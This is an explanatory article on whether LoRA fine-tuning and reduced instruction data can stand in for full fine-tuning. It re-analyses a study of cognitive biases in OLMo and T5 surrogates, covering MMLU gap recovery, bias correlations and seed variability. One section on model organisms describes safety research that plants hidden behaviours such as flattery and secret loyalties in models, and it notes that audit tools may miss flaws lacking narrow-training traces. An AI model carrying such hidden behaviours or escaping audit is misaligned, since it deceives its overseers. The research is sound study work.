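# Can LoRA and reduced instruction data stand in for full fine-tuning?

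## What is a surrogate model, and why train one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of general text. After pretraining, it can continue almost any passage, but it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it to follow instructions using instruction data, which consists of example requests with good answers. This stage, called instruction tuning, uses far less data than pretraining but shapes most of what users see, and researchers want to know what else it changes.

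The direct way to find out where a model's behaviour comes from is to train the same pretrained model repeatedly, changing one part of the training at a time. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this to test whether human-like errors of judgement in language models come from pretraining or from the instruction data. Training two pretrained models on two instruction datasets, with three repeats of each combination, already takes twelve training runs.

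The repeats are necessary because training involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples, and the same recipe can produce quite different results with different seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They calculated that, with this much variation, it would take about 11 runs per recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, both of which were beyond their budget. Behavioural measures also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

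Each of these runs is expensive if the researcher uses full fine-tuning, which updates every weight of the pretrained model (the weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside the network). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write it as a move from the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ to new weights $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, in small steps that increase

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

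Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the good answer, and the sum adds up the log-probability the model gives each token of the answer, given the request and the answer so far. The change $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, so each variant of a seven-billion-parameter model requires computing and storing seven billion numbers.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) treats this as a general problem that arises because nobody can train a large model over and over, so researchers experiment on a substitute that takes less compute to train. In pretraining research, the substitute is usually a smaller model. In fine-tuning research, researchers can also keep the same pretrained model and use less compute for the further training. The resulting model is a surrogate, which they study in place of the fully fine-tuned model. The fully fine-tuned model is the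 reference model, the one they want to know about.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that transform the signal passing through each layer. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each chosen matrix $W$ alone and trains a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so their product has the same shape as $W$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by $r$ means the researcher doesn't have to retune the other settings every time $r$ changes.

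The number $r$ is the rank. Every column of $BA$ is a mixture of the $r$ columns of $B$, so the correction can change a layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only a few such directions, and on some of their tasks a rank of one or two was enough in a model whose matrices were 12,288 wide. Instruction tuning on a broad dataset may need more. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, provided the rank is high enough and the corrections cover all the layers.

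$A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for $B$ (which determines the direction in which training adjusts it) is proportional to $A$, and the gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$. With random numbers in $A$, the first step changes $B$, and from then on both can change. In a LoRA run, the seed therefore fixes the starting values of $A$ as well as the order of the data.

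In models of seven or eight billion parameters, a weight matrix $W$ is commonly 4096 by 4096. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million of its weights. At rank 64, $A$ and $B$ have 262,144 entries each, so LoRA trains 0.52 million numbers, or 3% as many. At rank 512 it trains 4.2 million, or 25%. At rank 2048, $A$ and $B$ together would have as many entries as $W$, but their product still could not express every possible change to it.

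After training, the researcher can permanently add the correction to $W$. The surrogate then has the same architecture and size as the reference model, so any test that runs on one also runs on the other.

### Where the saving comes from

The main saving is memory. Training a model requires memory for the weights, a gradient for each trainable weight, and the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages per trainable weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. *SlideDP* (2026) lists the memory needed for full fine-tuning in the common mixed-precision format: 2 bytes per parameter for the working weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weights and 8 for Adam's averages. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, a breakdown that goes back to *ZeRO* (2019). A frozen weight needs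 only the 2 bytes for its working copy.

LoRA's own matrices still need gradients and optimiser state, so the saving shrinks as the rank grows. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) puts LoRA at around 2 bytes per parameter, which is about right at low rank. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChunkFT*, give a formula that includes the rank. They store gradients at higher precision, which brings full fine-tuning to 18 bytes. If every matrix in a seven-billion-parameter model measured 4096 by 4096, their formula would give these figures:

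| Method | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 18 | 126 GB |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 6.5 | 46 GB |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 2.6 | 18 GB |

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results whose memory use grows with the length of the texts and the number processed at once. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor even with one example at a time. LoRA at rank 16 needed 14 GB for one example and 65 GB for 64. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

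The saving in time is smaller, and the sources disagree about it. By Thinking Machines' count, full fine-tuning of an $N$ by $N$ matrix takes $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to run the layer forward, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last of these and adds $6Nr$ for its small matrices. For the 4096-wide matrix, that comes to 70% of the full cost at rank 64 but 92% at rank 512. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that LoRA adds computation, most noticeably on a single processor, and speeds up training mainly where many processors would otherwise spend time exchanging gradients. Hu and colleagues measured a 25% speedup on GPT-3, which ran across many processors. So LoRA reliably lets a researcher train on hardware that could not otherwise hold the job, but training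 may not finish much sooner.

Even the memory argument for LoRA is weaker than it was. Liu and colleagues' method updates every weight but rotates through the model one chunk at a time, so it needs to store gradients and optimiser state only for the current chunk. It fitted a seven-billion-parameter model into 13.7 GB, about what LoRA needs, and took 4,480 seconds on a short job that LoRA finished in 3,653. Researchers now have a viable alternative to LoRA at that scale, though LoRA remains one of the most widely used methods of resource-efficient fine-tuning.

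To save a lot of time, the researcher has to cut the data. Downsampling means training on a sample of the instruction data, usually one that keeps the proportions of its parts, so if translation exercises make up a tenth of the full collection, they also make up a tenth of the sample. Itzhak and colleagues reduced one collection from 15 million examples to 350,000, which shortens a single pass through the data by a factor of about 43.

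### The usual check

A researcher who uses both LoRA and reduced instruction data needs some evidence that the surrogate still resembles the reference model, and a common choice is accuracy on MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled this benchmark from freely available practice exams and similar sources in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Its test set has 14,079 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 per subject. One of the easier questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options.

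Every question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each field would reach about 90%. In the original procedure, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. The test is attractive for checking a surrogate because it takes little compute, yields one number that other researchers recognise, and doesn't require anyone to read or grade the model's writing.

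### What a surrogate may have to match

A surrogate can resemble its reference model in capability, in behavioural profile, or in the conclusion that an experiment on it supports. It can match the reference model in one of these respects and differ in another, so a check on one is at best indirect evidence about the others.

Capability is how well a model does at tasks that have right answers. MMLU accuracy measures a part of it.

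A behavioural profile is a model's scores on many behavioural measures, such as how often it refuses a request, how readily it flatters, and how far an irrelevant number in the prompt shifts its estimates. A surrogate should match its reference model's profile, so one that flatters less is a worse surrogate, even if less flattery would be welcome in a product. The Greek experiments show that behaviour and accuracy can change separately. The best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5 on a 1,000-question test, against 77.2 for the model before training, and anyone looking at accuracy alone would have concluded that training did nothing. But the original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 recorded attempts, while the released fine-tuned ones reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Conversely, the unlucky seed lowered the model's accuracy by nearly eight points, but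 the model still reasoned in Greek.

Researchers often want either kind of score only to answer a comparative question, such as whether one dataset makes models more biased than another. Suppose the surrogates score five points too low after training on either dataset. Both scores are wrong, but the difference between them is correct, and so is the conclusion. If the error is instead five points with one dataset and zero with the other, a true difference of four points can change sign, even though neither surrogate is further from its reference model than before.

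*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) judges small models by this standard. A model with around a hundred million parameters cannot match a large one in capability, so the paper tests whether it ranks candidate training datasets in the same order. With standard learning rates (the size of each training step), agreement was modest, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Very small learning rates made the choice of data more reliable. LoRA can fail the same standard even when the model size is the same. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code produced broadly harmful behaviour with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that experiments on small models cannot establish by themselves that their results carry over to large ones,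 so researchers still have to run at least a few of the large-scale experiments they hoped to avoid.

### Who relies on surrogates

Outside studies of instruction tuning, the heaviest users of surrogate models may be AI safety researchers, who train models with known flaws to test methods for finding or removing them. They call these models model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used LoRA at rank 64 to plant 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. By varying the training, they produced 56 models for testing auditing tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five flawed LoRA models with a control trained on the same prompts but with well-behaved answers. Budgets limit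 the number of training runs even with LoRA. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports five seeds per configuration for models of up to 20 billion parameters, but only one seed at 70 billion.

Commercial services make the practice easier. Thinking Machines sells access to Tinker, which lets researchers write their own training procedures and run them on the company's hardware. VentureBeat reported that Tinker uses LoRA so that many customers' jobs can share the same machines.

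Model organisms are surrogates in a looser sense, because they usually have no reference model. They stand in for a model that might pick up the same flaw during ordinary training, so researchers cannot compare the two directly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that results about the inner workings of model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) identifies one way this can happen. Training on a narrow subject shifts a model's internal activity so consistently that researchers can identify the subject from it even while the model processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removes most of this trace. A flaw that arose in broad training might leave no such trace, so a detection tool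 that works well on the model organism could miss it.

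## How did one study check its surrogates?

Model organisms usually have no reference model, but Itzhak and colleagues had two for their 2025 study of judgement errors. These existing, fully fine-tuned models were counterparts to six of the study's twelve surrogates. The researchers compared the six with their counterparts on accuracy and behaviour, and published every model's scores, so readers can see how closely they matched.

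### Swapping the instruction data

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning can amplify some of these biases in language models, but they did not establish where the biases come from. The instruction data might create a bias or bring out one already learned in pretraining. Two models might also differ only because their training runs used different random seeds.

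To separate these explanations, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used a design they call cross-tuning. They started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's older T5-11B. OLMo's developers had already tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5 also had a tuned version, Flan-T5, trained on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks written as single requests and answers. Itzhak and colleagues trained both pretrained models on both datasets, using three seeds for each combination to show the effect of chance. They chose this pair because the two tuned models had different biases, and swapping datasets between models with similar biases would have revealed little.

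If the instruction data creates the biases, OLMo trained on Flan should resemble T5 trained on Flan. If pretraining creates them, it should resemble OLMo trained on Tulu-2 instead.

### How a bias becomes a number

The study measured 32 biases, and 30 of the tests came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each test gives the model two versions of the same decision, which differ only in an element known to bias people. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a marketing manager who must allocate a budget for promoting a new telephone package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses the manager's allocation from eleven options between 0% and 100%. The treatment version puts another question before this one, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The 87% figure is arbitrary, so a rational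 manager would ignore it.

In its most common form, the bias score for one such pair is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ is the answer to the control version, $a_2$ is the answer to the treatment version, and $k$ is 1 or -1, whichever makes a typically human shift come out positive. For anchoring, a higher allocation after the anchor counts as positive. Suppose the model chooses 40% without the anchor and 60% with it. Then $k$ is -1 and the score is 20/60, or 0.33. The score always lies between -1 and 1, and it measures relative change: a move from 10% to 20% scores 0.5, while a move from 80% to 90% scores only 0.11. Malberg and colleagues also have a more general version, which replaces each answer with its distance from a chosen point on the scale.

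A model's score on a bias is the average over 1,000 pairs, five for each of 200 management scenarios. A program that picked options at random scored almost exactly zero on average, so a score near zero can come from sound judgement or from answers that have little to do with the question. For example, the smallest Llama model that Malberg and colleagues tested looked surprisingly unbiased but failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests.

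The remaining two biases come from the 2024 study. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one of higher value, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is valid. Each bias is scored as the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks a target option, minus the same share for control prompts. Itzhak and colleagues added these biases because both became more visible after fine-tuning and were in opposite directions in the two reference models.

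### What the study economised on

The researchers applied LoRA to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They tried ranks of 64, 128, 256 and 512, with $\alpha$ equal to the rank or twice the rank, and learning rates from one millionth to one thousandth. This search used a single seed. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, they dropped the weaker settings, judging them mainly by MMLU score.

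To reduce the training required, they also downsampled Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, the size of Tulu-2. This made the comparison cleaner, since swapping the datasets then changed the content of the training data but not the amount.

Even so, the training was slow. An OLMo run took five days on four NVIDIA A40 GPUs, for about 5,500 steps of 128 examples, or roughly two passes through the data. A T5 run took ten days, for about 16,000 steps of 64 examples, or nearly three passes. At that rate, the twelve runs add up to 90 days on the four GPUs, not counting the search for settings. One pass through all of Flan would have taken a T5 model about 234,000 steps, or nearly five months on the same hardware.

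Tulu-2 was small enough to use in full, so the OLMo surrogates differ from their reference model mainly in the use of LoRA. The T5 surrogates were trained with LoRA on about one fortieth of the Flan examples. If they fall short of Flan-T5, either LoRA or the reduced data could be the cause.

### The check on accuracy

Before the full set of runs, Itzhak and colleagues trained each pretrained model on its original dataset with one seed and compared the result with the reference model. They required the surrogate to match at least 85% of the reference model's improvement on MMLU and looked for bias scores that pointed in similar directions.

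The 85% refers to gap recovery, the share of the reference model's gain over the base model that the surrogate also achieves:

$$\text{gap recovery} = \frac{S - B}{R - B}$$

Here $B$ is the accuracy of the base model (the pretrained model before any instruction tuning), $R$ is that of the reference model and $S$ is that of the surrogate. The published scores, in per cent, give these results:

| Model and data | Base | Reference | Surrogates (three seeds) | Gap recovery |
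|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B on Tulu-2 | 28.6 | 47 | 45, 46, 45 | 89% to 95% |
| T5-11B on Flan | 23.0 | 55 | 51, 51, 51 | 87.5% |

Gap recovery is stricter than a plain ratio of accuracies. The T5 surrogates have 93% of the reference model's accuracy, but guessing among four options would achieve much of that. Subtracting the base score removes most of the accuracy that guessing could explain. But the same percentage allows a larger shortfall where the reference model gained more. At 85% gap recovery, a T5 surrogate can be 4.8 points below its reference model, while an OLMo surrogate can be only 2.8 points below.

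The T5 surrogates passed so narrowly that a reader cannot confirm it from the published figures. A printed 51 can stand for anything from 50.5 to 51.5, and a printed 55 for anything from 54.5 to 55.5. The least favourable combination is

$$\frac{50.5 - 23.0}{55.5 - 23.0} = 84.6\%$$

and the most favourable gives 90.5%. Itzhak and colleagues had the unrounded scores and report that their models passed, and there is no reason to doubt them. But a pass mark that rounding can move a model across is a weak basis for treating 87% as good and 84% as bad.

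The two OLMo surrogates that scored 45 could also have fallen below the 85% line, to 84.1%. *OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports 47.3 for the reference model, and with that figure even a score of 44.5 would just reach 85%. But it reports 28.3 for the base model, while Itzhak and colleagues report 28.6, so mixing numbers from the two evaluations is a little risky.

A more serious problem than rounding is that the researchers chose the rank and learning rate that did best on MMLU, then used MMLU again to judge whether the resulting models were faithful. This is a reasonable way to find a well-trained model, but it means the surrogates were most likely to look good on accuracy, so the bias scores are more independent evidence.

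The check also covers only half of the surrogates. The other six, OLMo models trained on Flan and T5 models trained on Tulu-2, had no fully fine-tuned counterparts, and the cross-tuning argument depends on these six. Trusting them requires assuming that a recipe that worked for a pretrained model on one dataset also works on the other.

### The check on behaviour

For each bias, Itzhak and colleagues compared the three surrogates' average score with the reference model's score. Across the 32 biases, the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. They call these correlations strong and conclude that the surrogates largely preserve the original bias patterns. "Moderate" seems fairer, because squaring the correlations shows that the surrogates' averages account for about a quarter of the variation in the reference model's scores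 for OLMo and a third for T5.

Some of the individual scores are far apart, as these examples show:

| Measure | OLMo reference | OLMo surrogates | T5 reference | T5 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.06 | 0.14, -0.03, 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 |
| Framing effect | 0.35 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.44 | -0.06, 0.09, 0.29 |
| In-group bias | 0.45 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 | 0.90 | -0.04, -0.08, 0.67 |
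| Status-quo bias | -0.04 | -0.53, -0.44, 0.27 | 0.86 | -0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |
| Belief bias | -0.32 | -0.14, -0.26, -0.20 | 0.50 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.47 | 0.45, 0.46, 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 |

(The framing effect is a change of answer when the same facts come in different words. In-group bias favours members of one's own group, and status-quo bias favours leaving things as they are.)

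Flan-T5 has an in-group score of 0.90, close to the maximum. Two of its three surrogates show no such bias, while the third scores 0.67. All three have the same MMLU accuracy to the nearest point. Across all biases, the surrogates' average differs from the reference score by 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for T5.

These figures are hard to judge because nobody repeated the full fine-tuning with other seeds. Even two models fully fine-tuned with the same recipe would not correlate perfectly. If they reached only 0.6, a surrogate's 0.59 would be excellent. Without repeated runs, a reader cannot tell how much of the mismatch comes from LoRA and the smaller dataset and how much from chance.

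The authors also used a coarser comparison, which asks only whether a surrogate's bias has the right direction. For this they needed to decide when a score is too close to zero to have a direction. They took two groups of 1,000 test results and assumed a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible for scores between -1 and 1. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

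$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1^2}{1000}} \approx 0.045$$

and multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for significance at the 5% level, gives 0.088. They treated any score between -0.088 and 0.088 as neutral, and any two scores less than 0.088 apart as equivalent. A surrogate recipe agreed with the reference model on a bias if most seeds fell in the same category (positive, negative or neutral), or if the mean or median of the seeds was equivalent to the reference score.

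By this standard, Itzhak and colleagues report agreement in more than two thirds of cases, but their own table shows agreement on 20 of 32 biases for OLMo and 21 of 32 for T5, slightly less than two thirds. The standard is also generous. The OLMo reference model has 21 of its 32 scores inside the neutral zone, so agreement often means only that neither the reference model nor its surrogates had much of the bias.

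### Models group by pretraining

To find out where the biases come from, the study represented each model as a point, with the model's bias scores as coordinates. It did this once with one score per bias, giving 32 coordinates, and again with one score per scenario, giving 6,000. It then grouped the models by pretrained model or by instruction dataset and measured how well each grouping matched which points were close together.

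One of the study's measures, the silhouette score, compares each model's average distance to the other members of its group with its average distance to the members of the other group. The score runs from -1 to 1, and zero means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other. For comparison, the researchers also assigned models to groups at random, and they used the K-means algorithm to look for two compact groups without using information about how the models were trained.

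| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by pretrained model fit better than grouping by instruction data in both versions, and at least as well as the grouping K-means chose freely. With the 6,000 scenario scores, K-means reproduced the division between OLMo and T5 with only two exceptions. To test significance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times and counted how often the shuffled labels fit as well as the real ones. The silhouette for pretraining was significant in both versions. The silhouette for instruction data was significant only with the 6,000 scenario scores, so the datasets have a detectable but weaker effect.

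On belief bias, for example, the two reference models had scores of opposite sign, -0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for Flan-T5. After the swap, OLMo trained on Flan still scored below zero with every seed (-0.31, -0.31 and -0.06), and T5 trained on Tulu-2 still scored above zero (0.09, 0.10 and 0.06).

The models do form groups, but only loosely. With 32 scores, the average distance between models with different pretraining was 1.327, 12% more than the 1.183 between models with the same pretraining. For the instruction datasets, the corresponding difference was 4%. These numbers fit well with the claim in the paper's abstract that the biases come mainly from pretraining. On the project's web page, Itzhak and colleagues write that instruction tuning does not introduce the biases at all, which the clustering cannot establish.

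### Six models without LoRA

This conclusion depends more on the choice of surrogate than it may seem to. If LoRA or a smaller dataset leaves a model closer to its pretrained starting point than full fine-tuning would, the surrogates would group by pretraining partly because of how the researchers trained them. The T5 scores give some reason to worry about this, since several of the reference model's largest biases nearly disappeared in the surrogates.

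The study therefore repeated the analysis on six fully fine-tuned models released by other groups, three based on Llama 2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. In each set of three, some were fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and the rest on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. With the scenario scores, the silhouette was 0.096 when models were grouped by pretrained model, 0.014 when grouped by instruction dataset, and -0.001 when grouped randomly. The gap between the first two values is wider than it was among the surrogates, so LoRA alone cannot explain the pattern.

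Six models are too few for any shuffling test to reach the 5% level. There are only ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even the best-fitting division would come up by chance one time in ten. The comparison also has a flaw that the cross-tuning design avoids. One group, DICE, made all three Mistral models, while the Allen Institute and the team behind the chatbot Vicuna made the Llama ones, so any peculiarity of DICE's training recipe would look like an effect of Mistral's pretraining.

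The six models also don't test the surrogates, because none of them has a LoRA counterpart trained on the same data. They provide separate evidence for the claim about pretraining. The evidence that the surrogates' bias scores are accurate still comes from the comparison with OLMo's and T5's reference models.

The limitations Itzhak and colleagues list include their use of LoRA, the reduced Flan dataset, and the small number of pretrained models and instruction datasets in the controlled experiment. They explain that it is hard to find good models that have public data and training recipes and also differ in their biases. They add that pretraining models from scratch could have strengthened their case but would have cost too much.

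## Could the check tell a good surrogate from a wrong one?

The OLMo and T5 surrogates passed their check, but a pass means little unless a poor surrogate would have failed. A researcher can test this by running the same check on a wrong-data control, a model trained like the surrogate but on different instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues had six such models because cross-tuning trained each pretrained model on the other's dataset. They did not use these models to test the check, but they published every score, so a reader can do it. The statistics below are calculated from those scores, which the researchers rounded to two decimals.

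### The wrong data passes

The OLMo reference model was trained on Tulu-2, so OLMo trained on Flan is the wrong surrogate for it. Yet the Flan-trained model scores 47% on MMLU with all three seeds, the same as the reference model. Its gap recovery is therefore 100%, or at least 95% allowing for rounding, while the surrogates trained on Tulu-2 reach 89% to 95%. A researcher who chose a surrogate by MMLU accuracy would pick the Flan-trained model over those trained on Tulu-2.

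Comparing the bias scores doesn't reveal the mistake either. The table compares each group's average over three seeds with the reference model across the 32 biases. The last column uses the study's own standard for whether a bias has the right direction.

| Surrogates | MMLU gap recovery | Correlation with reference | Average difference from reference | Biases that agree in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
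| OLMo on Tulu-2 (right data) | 89% to 95% | 0.49 | 0.12 | 20 of 32 |
| OLMo on Flan (wrong data) | 100% | 0.67 | 0.09 | 23 of 32 |
| T5 on Flan (right data) | 87.5% | 0.49 | 0.17 | 21 of 32 |
| T5 on Tulu-2 (wrong data) | 72% to 78% | 0.49 | 0.16 | 23 of 32 |

For OLMo, the wrong-data models look better on every measure, but this could easily be luck. With only 32 biases, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.72 for the right data and from 0.43 to 0.83 for the wrong data, and a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.19. The correlations also depend heavily on one bias. Without the endowment effect (overvaluing things because one owns them), they are 0.56 for the right data and 0.68 for the wrong data. So the wrong-data models match the reference at least as well as the right-data ones, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that they match it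 better.

For T5, the MMLU check does reject the wrong data. The T5 models trained on Tulu-2 recover about 75% of the gap, and all of them are too far below 85% for rounding to change the result. But their bias scores are as close to Flan-T5's as those of the models that passed. So here the check correctly rejected the data but didn't separate models that behave like the reference from models that don't.

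The T5 scores in Itzhak and colleagues' paper give a correlation of 0.49, but a figure caption in the paper reports 0.59. Rounding is far too small to explain the gap. The caption may have a misprint, or the figure may use slightly different data. Their reported OLMo correlation, also 0.49, agrees with their table. If 0.59 is correct, the right data has a small lead over the wrong data for T5, well within the margin of error.

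Flan is partly the right data for a model meant to resemble one trained on Tulu-2, because nearly a third of Tulu-2's examples come from the Flan collection. The check might detect a surrogate trained on data that has nothing in common with Tulu-2. But the purpose of the experiment was to compare the effects of Flan and Tulu-2, so a check that can't distinguish them is too coarse for it.

### The same recipe with another seed

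A model trained on the right data with a different seed should pass any reasonable check. The three OLMo surrogates trained on Tulu-2 pass on accuracy, scoring 45%, 46% and 45%, but their status-quo bias scores are -0.53, -0.44 and 0.27. Someone who trained only one model could therefore report a strong preference for change (the first run) or a preference for leaving things alone (the third). The gap of 0.80 between those two runs is about nine times the difference that Itzhak and colleagues treat as too small to matter.

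The T5 surrogates are even less consistent. All three score 51% on MMLU, but their individual correlations with Flan-T5 are -0.01, 0.16 and 0.60, so most of the agreement in their averaged profile comes from one run. The three T5 models trained on the wrong data have correlations of 0.35, 0.37 and 0.37, so two of the three right-data models resemble Flan-T5 less than any of the wrong-data models do. Itzhak and colleagues first validated their recipe with a single seed, so a profile comparison at that stage would have depended heavily on which seed they used.

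Some behaviour is more stable than this. In the Greek experiments by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the share of answers that omitted the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3% across the three seeds, but the model kept reasoning in Greek with every seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that fine-tuning made models more harmful with every seed, though the size of the increase varied. One run can at least establish the direction of an effect for behaviours like these, but not for status-quo bias in OLMo.

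Itzhak and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as modest, only slightly larger for bias scores than for MMLU scores in 17 subject categories. But whether it is large depends on what a researcher wants to distinguish. The average standard deviation across seeds is 0.10 for OLMo on Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 on Flan, and many biases have scores closer to zero than that.

### How reproducible is a profile?

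The intraclass correlation puts this comparison into one number. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. In a medical study, the variance of interest might be the real differences in blood pressure between patients, and the rest would be variation between repeated measurements of the same patient. Here, each bias takes the place of a patient and each seed the place of a measurement. The simplest version of the formula is

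$$\text{ICC} = \frac{M_B - M_W}{M_B + (k-1)M_W}$$

where $k$ is the number of seeds, $M_B$ is the mean square between biases (which grows when the biases have different average scores), and $M_W$ is the mean square within biases (which grows when the seeds disagree about the same bias). For OLMo on Tulu-2, $M_B$ is 0.0956 and $M_W$ is 0.0204, so

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{0.0956 - 0.0204}{0.0956 + 2 \times 0.0204} = 0.55$$

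About 55% of the variation in a single model's profile is stable, a reliability of 0.55, and the rest changes with the seed. Reliability is slightly higher for OLMo on Flan (0.61) and lower for T5 on Tulu-2 (0.32) and T5 on Flan (0.11). *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's guideline, under which values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate and lower values are poor, though Liljequist and colleagues point out that what counts as good enough depends on the use.

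These are rough estimates. The 95% interval is about 0.35 to 0.73 for OLMo on Tulu-2 and about -0.1 to 0.35 for T5 on Flan, so the T5 runs may have no reproducible profile. The calculation also assumes that every bias is equally noisy, which is untrue. OLMo's status-quo scores vary greatly between seeds, while its scores for "not invented here" syndrome (dismissing ideas from outside one's own group) are always near zero.

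Low reproducibility limits how well a surrogate can agree with anything, because random variation can't correlate with the reference model except by accident. Averaging helps. The reliability of an average of three seeds is

$$\frac{3 \times \text{ICC}}{1 + 2 \times \text{ICC}}$$

which comes to 0.79 for OLMo on Tulu-2 and 0.27 for T5 on Flan. The highest correlation to expect between such an average and a fixed target is the square root of its reliability, or 0.89 for OLMo and 0.52 for T5. The T5 surrogates' 0.49 is nearly at this ceiling, so no amount of improvement in the recipe could have raised it much unless it also made the runs more consistent.

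The ceiling is lower still if the reference model is itself one draw from a noisy process. Suppose full fine-tuning is as variable as LoRA. Then even a perfect surrogate recipe for OLMo, averaged over three seeds, would be expected to reach a correlation of only

$$\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.55} \approx 0.66$$

The wrong-data OLMo models scored 0.67. They agree with the reference about as well as perfect surrogates could be expected to, so this check can't show an advantage for the right data.

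The same assumption gives a ceiling of 0.17 for T5, far below the 0.49 that the surrogates achieved. Either Flan-T5's profile is more stable than its surrogates' profiles, or the surrogates scored unusually high because of one lucky seed. Only repeated full fine-tuning runs could show which explanation is right.

### Correlation ignores size

Even a high correlation would not show that a surrogate has the right amount of bias. If each of a surrogate's scores were one fifth of the reference model's, the correlation would still be 1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which one rater scores higher than the other at low values and lower at high values, yet the correlation is 0.94.

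The T5 results are similar. Flan-T5 has an in-group bias of 0.90 and a status-quo bias of 0.86, while its surrogates average 0.19 on both. On the disposition effect (selling winning assets too soon and holding on to losers), Flan-T5 scores -0.58 and the surrogates average -0.01. Across all 32 biases, each 0.10 increase in Flan-T5's score corresponds to an increase of only about 0.02 in the surrogates' average. A researcher who used these surrogates to find Flan-T5's most serious biases would badly underestimate several of them.

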